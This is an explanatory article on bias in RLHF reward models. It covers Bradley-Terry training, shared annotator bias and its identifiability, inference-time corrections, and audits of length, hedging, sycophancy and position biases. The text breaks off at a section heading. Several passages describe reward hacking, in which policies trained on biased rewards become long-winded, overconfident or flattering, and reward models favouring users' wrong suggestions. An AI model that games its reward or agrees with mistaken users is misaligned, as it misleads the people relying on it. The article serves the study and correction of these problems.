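# Reward-model bias and whether it can be corrected at inference time

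## How a reward model is trained and what counts as bias in it

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Companies that build large language models use reward models in place of human graders because people could not grade every response a model produces during training. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

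The reward is a prediction, and its errors can be systematic. Many reward models score responses higher for length, a confident tone or agreement with the user, whether or not the response is good. Training on such scores can produce a language model that is long-winded, overconfident or flattering. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Developers can retrain the reward model on better data, at some expense. A cheaper approach, inference-time correction, changes how the trained reward model computes or reports its scores without retraining it.

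### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. OpenAI set the pattern with its InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). It hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so about 33,000 prompts gave a large set of comparisons. Labels can also come from automatic checks against a known answer or from another language model, both of which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists among the usual sources.

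The network starts out as an ordinary language model, the base model. Engineers take off its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and put a small layer in its place that outputs one number. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write this out as

r = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state (a long list of numbers that the network has computed by the time it reaches the end of the response), w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The score can only respond to what is already present in h, and the base model's earlier training shaped much of h before anyone compared two responses.

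To get from pairs to numbers, developers need an assumption about how preferences relate to scores. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B depends only on the difference in strength:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

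The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training then adjusts the network so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one and grows steadily as the order reverses.

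The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero.

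Suppose a prompt has two candidate answers, a short correct one and a long one with a mistake, and the short answer is better by 1.0 on the reward scale. An accurate reward model predicts that the short answer is preferred with probability σ(1.0) = 0.73. A second reward model scores the content the same way but adds 1.5 to the long answer for its length. The difference in scores is now 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the predicted probability that the short answer is preferred drops to σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The length bonus can't be detected from this difference alone, because an accurate model's scores would also differ by −0.5 if the long answer really were better by half a point.

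In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used FsfairX, a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, to score two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer was plain and correct. The other had bold type, several paragraphs and a cheerful opening, but explained the colours by an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. The wrong answer scored slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the wrong answer a 0.504 probability of being preferred. Whether such a small gap does any harm depends on how the score is used.

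### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This selection is not probabilistic, so the higher-scoring response always beats the lower-scoring one, however small its lead. In the worked example, the long wrong answer always beats the short one, and the wrong answer about leaves always wins with a lead of just 0.0156.

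Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this would drive the policy to whatever odd text the reward model happens to score highest, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is

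average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the reference is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales. Let β be 0.5 and let the reference model give the two answers in the example equally often. With accurate rewards, the trained policy gives the short correct answer about 7.4 times as often as the long one. With the length bonus it gives the long wrong answer 2.7 times as often as the short one, and with β at 0.1 that factor rises to almost 150.

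A reward model can also label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, with no reward model in the training loop. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but replaces each reward with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The pairs still need labels, and a reward model supplies them more cheaply than people do. Shinoda and colleagues scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts and labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest as dispreferred. These labels do not record how close the scores were, so a biased comparison looks the same in the data as a sound one.

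These uses depend on different properties of the score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to pick out the good ones. That is true for best-of-N and labelling, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant there has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still train different policies, and a correction to a reward model can have little effect on a ranking test but a large effect on training.

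### Bias and random error

People who compare responses often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Disagreement alone is not a sign of bias, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for it. Sun and colleagues list the assumptions that lead to the model's formula: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator compares slightly distorted versions of the two values, and the difference between the distortions is a new random draw each time from a logistic distribution centred on zero. Over many comparisons these errors cancel out, so the share of votes for the short answer in the example settles at 73%, and a reward model trained on those votes can recover the true difference of 1.0.

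The calculation changes if the annotators all lean the same way. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) starts from this problem. The Bradley-Terry model treats each label as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality, but a bias that annotators share does not average out. If every annotator adds 1.5 for length, the short answer gets 38% of the votes, and collecting more votes only makes the estimate of that 38% more precise. Training then moves the reward model away from the right answer, because on such data predicting 0.38 gives an average loss of 0.66, while predicting the correct 0.73 gives a loss of 0.94.

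Agreement between annotators is a poor safeguard against this. If two responses were equally good but one was longer, annotators with no leaning would agree on a winner half the time, while annotators who shared the bonus of 1.5 would agree about 70% of the time. A developer who watched only the agreement rate would think the data had improved.

A reward model is biased if its scores systematically depend on an attribute that, by a stated standard, should not affect them. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels alone cannot distinguish an attribute that people rightly value from a bias that all the annotators share, so the standard has to come from outside the labels.

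### Choosing a standard

A usable standard for length bias is that an answer's length should not change its ranking when its correctness is held fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this with grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, they had a language model produce a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often a reward model ranked each correct version above the incorrect answer. If both versions win equally often, length is not distorting the ranking. If the padded version wins more often, the model rewards length, and if it wins less often, the model penalizes it.

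The test allows padding to affect a reward model's score. A reader may reasonably prefer a 171-word answer to a school problem over a 477-word one, so a small penalty for the longer version is not obviously a mistake. The reward model is clearly wrong only when padding changes whether a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

Requiring scores to show no correlation with length is a different standard, which is easy to measure but much harder to defend. Suppose the prompt asks for every step of a procedure. Complete answers will tend to be longer than incomplete ones, so a reward model that tracked only completeness would still produce scores that rise with length. Forcing the correlation to zero would mean lowering the scores of complete answers. This is overcorrection, which removes legitimate signal along with the bias. Lamparth and colleagues build this concern into their definition,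 under which a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known. They note that length may well not be spurious by this definition, because it is often associated with things that make a response better.

A reward model can also be biased when length and score have zero correlation overall. If it added points for length on essay questions and subtracted them on mathematics questions, it could show no correlation across both and still pick badly on each. Fein and colleagues raise a related objection to corrections tuned on statistics that pool all prompts. In best-of-N sampling, the candidates all answer the same prompt, so the relation between length and score within that set is what matters.

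Holding correctness fixed requires questions with checkable answers, and much of what people ask language models for, such as advice or a piece of writing, has no checkable answer. It also gives little information about how a reward model chooses between two correct answers. A reward model could consistently favour the longer one without ever ranking a wrong answer above a right one, and this would still teach a policy to ramble. *RewardBench 2* includes questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. To do well on them, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap in score between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right answers.

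Other attributes need other standards. For expressions of doubt, Fein and colleagues rank the possible answers: a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer should score lowest. Setting a standard for agreement with the user is harder, because agreeing is right when the user is right. For some attributes, correctness doesn't help set a standard. Ferrara and colleagues consider responses signed with a first name that suggests a gender or an ethnicity. The standard could be that training keeps each kind of name as frequent as it was in the reference model, or that the two kinds appear equally often. They call this choice a normative decision, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle it.

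### Where bias can enter, and ways to correct it

Researchers point to three sources of bias in a reward model. Annotators may share a preference for an attribute such as length. The training data may link an attribute to quality by accident, for example if the better responses happen to be longer or to come from one language model with a recognisable style. The base model may also have biases that the reward model inherits, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) claims.

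The remedies differ in how much of the reward model they change. Retraining changes the data, the loss or the architecture, and is the standard for judging methods that need less computation. Adjusting scores is the lightest option. A length penalty, for instance, subtracts a fixed amount per character from the reward. Editing activations removes or overwrites the part of the hidden state that carries the unwanted attribute. *SteerRM* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state down into more interpretable features. *BiasReducer* is similar but changes the weights w instead of the hidden state h. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for a response instead of one number, which shows how uncertain the score is. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the mean or the minimum, in the hope that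 they do not all make the same mistake. A reward model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, although *RLBFF* (2025) puts this at roughly a hundred times the computation of an ordinary score.

Shinoda and colleagues tested a length penalty that subtracts 0.001 per character from the score. If the long answer in the worked example is 1,500 characters longer than the short one, the penalty exactly cancels the reward model's 1.5-point bonus, and the probability returns to 0.73. If it is 3,000 characters longer and the bonus is still 1.5, the penalty overshoots by 1.5 points, so the short answer wins even when the long one is better by a full point. Choosing the right penalty requires knowing the size of the bias, which the original reward model does not provide.

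Most of these corrections nevertheless start from the scores or hidden states of the original reward model, meaning the trained model before any changes. *BiasReducer* chooses the edit strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on a held-out set of preference labels by more than a fixed amount. If the people or models that produced those labels favoured long answers, removing the length bonus lowers the measured accuracy, and the rule stops the edit early. Adjusting w also cannot recover a distinction that the hidden state does not contain, such as the difference between a real plant hormone and an invented one. Each correction that starts from the original reward model may therefore pass on that model's errors instead of repairing them.

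## What preference labels can and cannot reveal about bias

Even a reward model trained perfectly on unlimited comparisons would reproduce its annotators' leanings. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove this for annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. In their account, an annotator has an implicit preference distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible response, and chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities. The reward that best fits the choices is the logarithm of this distribution, plus a constant. They also trained a small neural network on about 33,000 simulated choices between points on a line, and it recovered the distribution used to generate them.

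If an annotator favours long answers, a reward model trained perfectly on their labels will favour them to the same degree. To correct the model, a developer has to know how much of that preference is bias. Disagreement between annotators seems like a good place to start, since people who disagree about the same answers can't all be judging quality correctly.

### A model with one bias per annotator

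Ferrara and colleagues build on an earlier method for ranking items from biased judgments. The developer first declares an attribute, such as bullet points. Let δ be 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 for one that does not. Annotator k adds a personal bias, θ_k, to the reward of every response with the attribute, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P_k(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) + θ_k δ(A) − r(B) − θ_k δ(B) )

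where r is the true reward. If every θ_k is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The two bias terms also cancel when both responses have bullet points or neither does, so votes on such pairs depend on r alone. The bias matters only in cross-group comparisons, where one response has the attribute and the other lacks it.

The simplest cross-group comparison is between two versions of the same answer, one with bullet points and one without. If bullet points are really worth a, annotator k picks the bulleted version with probability σ(a + θ_k). Suppose one annotator picks it 62% of the time and another 82% of the time. Inverting the logistic function gives a + θ_1 = 0.5 and a + θ_2 = 1.5. These are two equations with three unknowns, and many sets of values satisfy them:

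| True worth of bullet points | Bias of annotator 1 | Bias of annotator 2 | Votes for bullets, annotator 1 | Votes for bullets, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 82% |

In every row, annotator 2 leans towards bullet points by 1.0 more than annotator 1 does. The rows differ in whether bullet points make an answer worse, make no difference or make it better.

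Other kinds of comparison do not distinguish the rows of the table either. If the plain version's content is better by 1.0, annotator 1 picks the bulleted version with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38 under every row. The choice of row still matters a great deal to anyone using the reward. For example, a bulleted answer whose content is worse than a plain answer's by 0.5 should lose if bullet points are worth nothing and win if they are worth 1.

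### What the votes determine

Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is the only new one that their model introduces. Their Theorem 3 starts from any reward r and set of biases θ that fit the votes as well as possible. Every other equally good fit has the form

reward r + cδ + h, biases θ_k − c for every k

for some number c. The term h stands for any amount that is the same for both responses in each compared pair. It is the familiar freedom to shift all the scores for a prompt, and it has no effect on comparisons. The number c moves value between the attribute and the annotators, as in the table. Corollary 4 restates the result in terms of averages: the votes determine how far each annotator's bias lies from the mean bias, but they do not determine the mean.

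For the proof, suppose two fits predict the same votes on a cross-group pair. If the second fit raises the reward gap in favour of the bulleted response by c, it must lower the bias of each annotator who judged that pair by c. If one of them also judged another cross-group pair, the bias of everyone else who judged that second pair must also fall by c, and so on through the whole pool.

This chain requires each vote to carry the identity of the annotator who cast it. It also requires the annotators to overlap, so that a path of shared cross-group comparisons connects any two of them. Randomly assigning comparisons to annotators usually produces this overlap. MultiPref, one of the few public datasets with annotator identities, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of its 227 annotators. If the annotators split into two sets that never judged the same cross-group pair, each set has its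 own unknown c, and a developer can't compare biases between the sets. Even when annotators overlap, the best-fitting bias is infinite for anyone who always picks the bulleted response.

With good data, a developer can find an annotator who is more biased toward an attribute than the others. But if all the annotators are equally biased, comparing them shows no differences, and their labels look the same as those of unbiased annotators judging an attribute that deserves its reward.

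Ordinary reward-model training assumes zero-centred errors, as Sun and colleagues note, and so assumes that the mean bias is zero. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, which credits the whole shared preference to the bullet points. Training could hardly do otherwise, because a reward model receives the prompt and the response but not who voted. Ferrara and colleagues show that it can learn the bias that annotators share but cannot represent their individual deviations. The votes identify only those deviations, so they leave open how much shared bias the reward model can learn.

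### An older and more general version of the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed more generally that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, sensible or not, that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake and plan well, or may hate cake and plan as badly as possible. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour.

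Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the usual remedy for too many explanations, choosing the simplest, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and merely happens to act this way. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without claiming a proof, that a realistic account is longer because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

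One objection is that people regularly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that did not come from observation alone. They hope a small set of such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. They mention an early attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner, which usually but not always picks the better option, and adapts it to fit systematically irrational behaviour.

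BA-DPO shows how a few assumptions can reduce the ambiguity in preference labels. The Bradley-Terry model already treats annotators as noisily rational planners, and Ferrara and colleagues add one constant bias per annotator. Apart from harmless shifts that affect both responses in a pair equally, this reduces the ambiguity from every possible reward function to a single unknown number for each declared attribute. The remaining ambiguity is far easier to resolve, provided that the assumptions hold. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions whether the bias is constant, since an annotator's judgments may shift with working conditions. If those conditions shift everyone's judgments in the same direction, the shift becomes part of the shared bias, and comparing annotators will not reveal it.

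### When the labels are anonymous

Without annotator identities, preference labels cannot reveal even the differences between annotators. If the two annotators in the table, who disagree about bullet points, cast equal numbers of votes, the bulleted version gets 72% of them. It would get the same share from a pool of identical annotators who all favour it by 0.94.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a general form of this. Its Proposition 5.2 applies to M-estimators, which choose parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, as nearly all reward-model training does. Without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance, across people, of the difference in reward between two responses. The estimate need not approach the true variance, however much data there is.

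Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons (Proposition 5.1). In their example, 90% of people slightly prefer a response, rating it 0.5 above the alternative, while the other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 below. The response wins 56% of the votes, although its average reward is 0.6 lower. It would also win 56% if everybody mildly preferred it, by 0.24, so the vote share can't distinguish the two populations.

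A developer can work out the variance by knowing which pairs of votes came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. In the bullet-point example, someone drawn at random and asked twice picks the bulleted version both times with probability 0.528. If everyone were alike, the probability would be 0.72 squared, or 0.518. The excess comes entirely from differences between people. Given this excess and the true average difference of 1.0, the formula that Shirali and colleagues derive gives a variance of 0.246, close to the correct 0.25. In practice, the developer would also have to estimate the average difference, and would need many votes to measure a gap of one percentage point.

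Shirali and colleagues show that learning the average itself becomes possible if a member of every type of user labels every pair. They tested this with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained only on labels that all three types had agreed on. Their method discards every comparison on which the types disagree, and they prove that with more than three types any consistent method of this kind must do the same. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores keeps those comparisons but takes more resources.

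*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the time each choice took, which is easier to collect. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person chooses. A large difference in value makes the evidence drift faster, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. In the example above, the offended 10% would answer faster than the majority, who have only a mild preference. With suitable weights on the response times, the average preference can be estimated even if each anonymous person votes only once.

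The method assumes that everybody has the same boundary, since otherwise a hasty annotator could look like one with strong opinions. Echenique and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, because standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times. The one relevant result from preference data comes from *ResponseRank* (2025), which also tries to use response times and reports a weak signal in its dataset, with a median correlation of only −0.08 within annotators.

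All of these methods measure annotators' preferences, which include any bias the annotators share. In every row of the table, the average preference for the bulleted version is 1.0. Response times would recover that average correctly but would not show whether the bullet points or the annotators were responsible for it.

### Data that would reveal a shared bias

The most direct solution is to find some annotators without the bias. For them θ_k is zero, so their votes on otherwise identical answers show what the attribute is worth. If they pick the bulleted version half the time, the middle row of the table is correct, and if they pick it 73% of the time, the bottom row is. The theorem then determines everyone else's bias, as long as these annotators overlap with the rest. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it to future work. The votes cannot confirm that an annotator is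 unbiased, so a developer would need some other reason to trust them, such as their training or the fact that they worked from a verified answer.

Asking more judges to check the labels is a weaker safeguard. *JABER* (2026) describes an annotator who prefers a longer but incorrect response. Two later checks support the label, which could mean that the label is right or that the judges also favor long answers. A procedure that treats the checks as independent assigns more confidence to the wrong label. *JABER* allows for both explanations and looks for a more informative check, such as working through the calculation in a mathematics problem instead of collecting a third general impression.

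Distributional reward models have a similar gap and a similar remedy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that predicts both a mean and a spread for each response's score. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Two additional judgments about single responses remove this ambiguity. Each gives the probability that a response exceeds a fixed level of quality. But if the people making those judgments share the bias, the recovered mean will contain it.

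Developers can also decide the missing number instead of measuring it. Of the two standards for names that Ferrara and colleagues consider, keeping the reference model's rate preserves any leaning that model already had. Equal rates, or any other target, require a change in the reward for the attribute. If p is the current rate and t the target, that change is

c = β [ log(t / (1 − t)) − log(p / (1 − p)) ]

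If a policy signs with a woman's name 96.7% of the time and β is 0.1, a target rate of one half gives c = −0.34. The policy's odds change by a factor of e^(c/β), so this small change in reward cuts the odds of a woman's name to about one thirtieth of their original value. The fit to the annotators' votes does not change, because the biases offset the shift in reward. Length has no comparable fair value, so this method has no obvious target for it.

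### Whether a later correction can add anything

These results suggest that a correction computed only from the reward model cannot separate a bias the annotators share from quality, because the model learned from labels that do not distinguish the two. They do not rule out inference-time correction in general, since some reward-model bias does not come from the annotators and corrections can use information from sources other than the labels.

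If a reward model adds 1.5 to the bulleted version of an answer, but the votes on such pairs support only 0.94, the excess of 0.56 is a mistake by the annotators' own standard. It could come from an accidental pattern in the training data or from the base model. Held-out votes can be used to detect and remove this excess if they include enough pairs in which the use of bullets and the quality of the content vary separately. A correction tuned on preference labels, such as *BiasReducer*, can therefore bring the reward model back to the annotators' preferences without solving the identification problem. Removing any of the remaining 0.94 requires information beyond the preference labels.

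If a developer declares that the name in a signature should be worth nothing, the ambiguity no longer matters for that attribute. The developer can score many answers under different names, measure the average difference and subtract all of it, regardless of how much came from the annotators and how much from the base model. This fully answers the pessimistic argument, but only by assuming the attribute's true value, which the labels cannot reveal. Few people would object to that assumption for names. It is riskier for bullet points. If the measured difference is 1.5 but bullet points are truly worth 0.4, subtracting the full 1.5 overcorrects by 0.4, and the developer cannot detect the mistake from the votes.

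An explicit assumption still has advantages over the hidden one in ordinary training, because other people can read it, dispute it and check whether the resulting policy meets the target. But any bias the developer did not think to declare stays in the reward.

A program can count the characters in a response or detect its bullet points without an annotator. These measurements show which responses have the attribute and how much of it, which is enough to apply a correction once its size has been chosen. They don't help in choosing that size, such as how much a length penalty should subtract from the reward per character.

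When a response can be checked, for example by running its code or comparing a sum with the known answer, the result is evidence about quality that doesn't depend on the annotators' tastes. If a reward model ranks long wrong answers above short right ones, such a check exposes the error even if every annotator would have made it too. This still assumes that correctness should outweigh length, but that assumption is much weaker than a claim about exactly how much length should count. Checking therefore answers the pessimistic argument only where it can separate right answers from wrong ones.

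**Information in the activations.** A reward model's hidden state h comes largely from the base model's earlier training on ordinary text, so it can contain information that the preference labels did not supply. For instance, h may encode that a step in a calculation is wrong, while the output weights w give that information little influence on the reward because the annotators overlooked such errors. Changing w or editing h could then make the reward model more accurate than the annotators.

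It is harder to decide which signals to strengthen and which to weaken. One set of output weights might give bullet points a value of 0 and another a value of 1, and both fit the votes equally well if the annotators' assumed biases can be adjusted to compensate. The hidden state doesn't identify which set is right. Ferrara and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Ng and others that separates the factors a reward should depend on from the spurious ones, with mathematical guarantees. Given Corollary 4, such guarantees must depend on information or assumptions beyond the votes.

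How much the activations help therefore depends on how a developer searches them. Contrasting long and short texts finds a direction for length, but removing it assumes that length should not count. Using held-out votes to limit the edit, as *BiasReducer* does, reintroduces the shared bias. Contrasting verified right and wrong answers adds new evidence. The activations could be most valuable here, because a signal for correctness learned from checkable problems might also work on questions that nobody can check. Testing this requires at least some trustworthy judgments on those harder questions.

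## Audits of released reward models

Several developers publish their reward models' weights, so outsiders can test what a model rewards without seeing the preference votes used to train it. They can write two responses, score both with the model and compare the scores. This measures the bias in the finished model, regardless of where that bias came from.

### The counterfactual test

The basic test is to change one attribute of a response, keep the content fixed, and compare the scores before and after. If adding bullet points to an answer raises its score from 1.2 to 1.9, their effect on that answer's score is 0.7. Repeating the test on many answers shows how often the attribute raises the score and by how much.

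Answers with bullet points often also differ in length, detail and subject. A correlation between scores and the number of bullet points in ordinary responses is easier to measure, but it mixes all these effects together.

Auditors usually have a language model edit the responses. It may also fix typos or add its own phrasing, and these changes can affect the score too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called RATE, which rewrites each response twice. GPT-4o first adds the attribute to the original response, then removes it from the result. The auditors compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so GPT-4o's incidental changes affect both scores.

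The second rewrite cancels only the side effects that both versions share. In one example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions 30-minute daily sessions, resistance training and cortisol. The longer sentence is also more specific and more technical, and a reward model could score it higher for any of these three reasons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues summarise the results with a skew rate:

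skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute scores higher

A reward model with no leaning would have a skew of 50%, but so could a model with opposite leanings on different kinds of prompt. Skew also doesn't measure the size of each gap, which matters for reinforcement learning.

### Padding a correct answer

Fein and colleagues audited five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which uses the same training pipeline on different base models. The Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth model comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model from 2023 built on the DeBERTa network.

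The length test measures how often a reward model scores a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one, before and after padding nearly triples the correct solution's length.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins, ordinary length | Correct solution wins, padded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
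| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its high accuracy when the correct solution is padded must come from the padding. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often rank a correct solution below an incorrect one because the correct one is padded.

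Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training data, which the models' developers curated to remove the preference for long answers. If so, the developers overcorrected during training, before anyone applied an inference-time correction. Alternatively, the padding may have made the answers worse, since the 8-billion-parameter language model that wrote it could have introduced a faulty step.

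The same four models give higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Both results can be true, because the benchmark pools many kinds of prompt and its longer responses may be better. A developer who saw only the correlation might add a length penalty, which would lower the scores of padded correct solutions even further.

### Hedging a correct answer

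Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score expressions of doubt by comparing "The answer is X" with a version that first admits uncertainty. The multiple-choice questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When they hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one direct, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one 26.5% of the time.

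By the audit's standard, a reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, because a hedged mistake misleads people less than a confident one. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong mathematics answer higher in 0.7% of cases. The results vary by subject. On PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable, AllenAI's model favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

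Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models penalise hedging only when they can recognise the correct answer, which would be reasonable. They separated the questions where each model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those where it did not. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 99.7% of the first group and 98.6% of the second, so its penalty for hedging barely depended on whether it could identify the answer. AllenAI's model came much closer to this pattern on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the direct version in 84.6% of the first group and 23.5% of the second.

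They also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label scored best. In a well-calibrated reward model, the high-confidence label would score best mainly on questions where the model ranks the correct answer first. The rank correlation between the best-scoring label and the correct answer's rank was 0.35 for the best of the five models and 0.001 for DeBERTa.

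### Agreeing with a mistaken user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to each question suggesting an answer from the user. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with 24% of wrong suggestions and 96% of correct ones, so wrong suggestions seldom overrode the facts. AllenAI's model agreed with 58% of wrong suggestions and nearly 100% of correct ones, which shows a much stronger bias towards the user's view. DeBERTa agreed with 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of correct ones, so its agreement barely depended on whether the user was right.

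The models probably guessed the right answer to some of the questions that passed the filter. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and if a suggestion changes a lucky pick, that doesn't show that the model abandoned something it knew. This matters most in mathematics, because the responses in this test give only a final answer without any working, which leaves the reward model little to judge. Four of the five models gave way to wrong suggestions most often on the mathematics questions. AllenAI's model did so on 76% of them, compared with 27% on PlausibleQA.

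### The order of the options

In one test for position bias, the question lists the possible answers in a sentence and the response names the correct one. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer from first to last in the list and left the response unchanged. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy changed by 24.3 points on mathematics, 1.8 points on MMLU and not at all on the reasoning tasks from BigBench. The four newer models generally favoured the first option, and DeBERTa the last.

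This is the best-controlled edit in the audit because the wording of the options stays the same. It may also be the least relevant to ordinary use. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely train or evaluate reward models on multiple-choice data. But they argue that a policy could still learn such a bias when following instructions that involve a list.

### Familiar writing styles

A reward model might also favour responses that read like the work of a particular language model. To measure this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses from 24 language models and calculated the probability that each of ten models assigned to each response. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's result. A high score means that a response resembles that model's style more than the others', rather than just being predictable prose.

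Across the ten styles, the average strength of the correlation with reward was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in how they rank responses. Some styles had stronger correlations. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest of which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

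This part of the audit used unedited responses, so its correlations may reflect quality, since text to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns unusually high probability may also be better. The reward models also do not simply favour the style of their own base model. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B started from Qwen3-0.6B, but its scores correlate slightly negatively (−0.05) with that model's style.

### Comparing reward models with people

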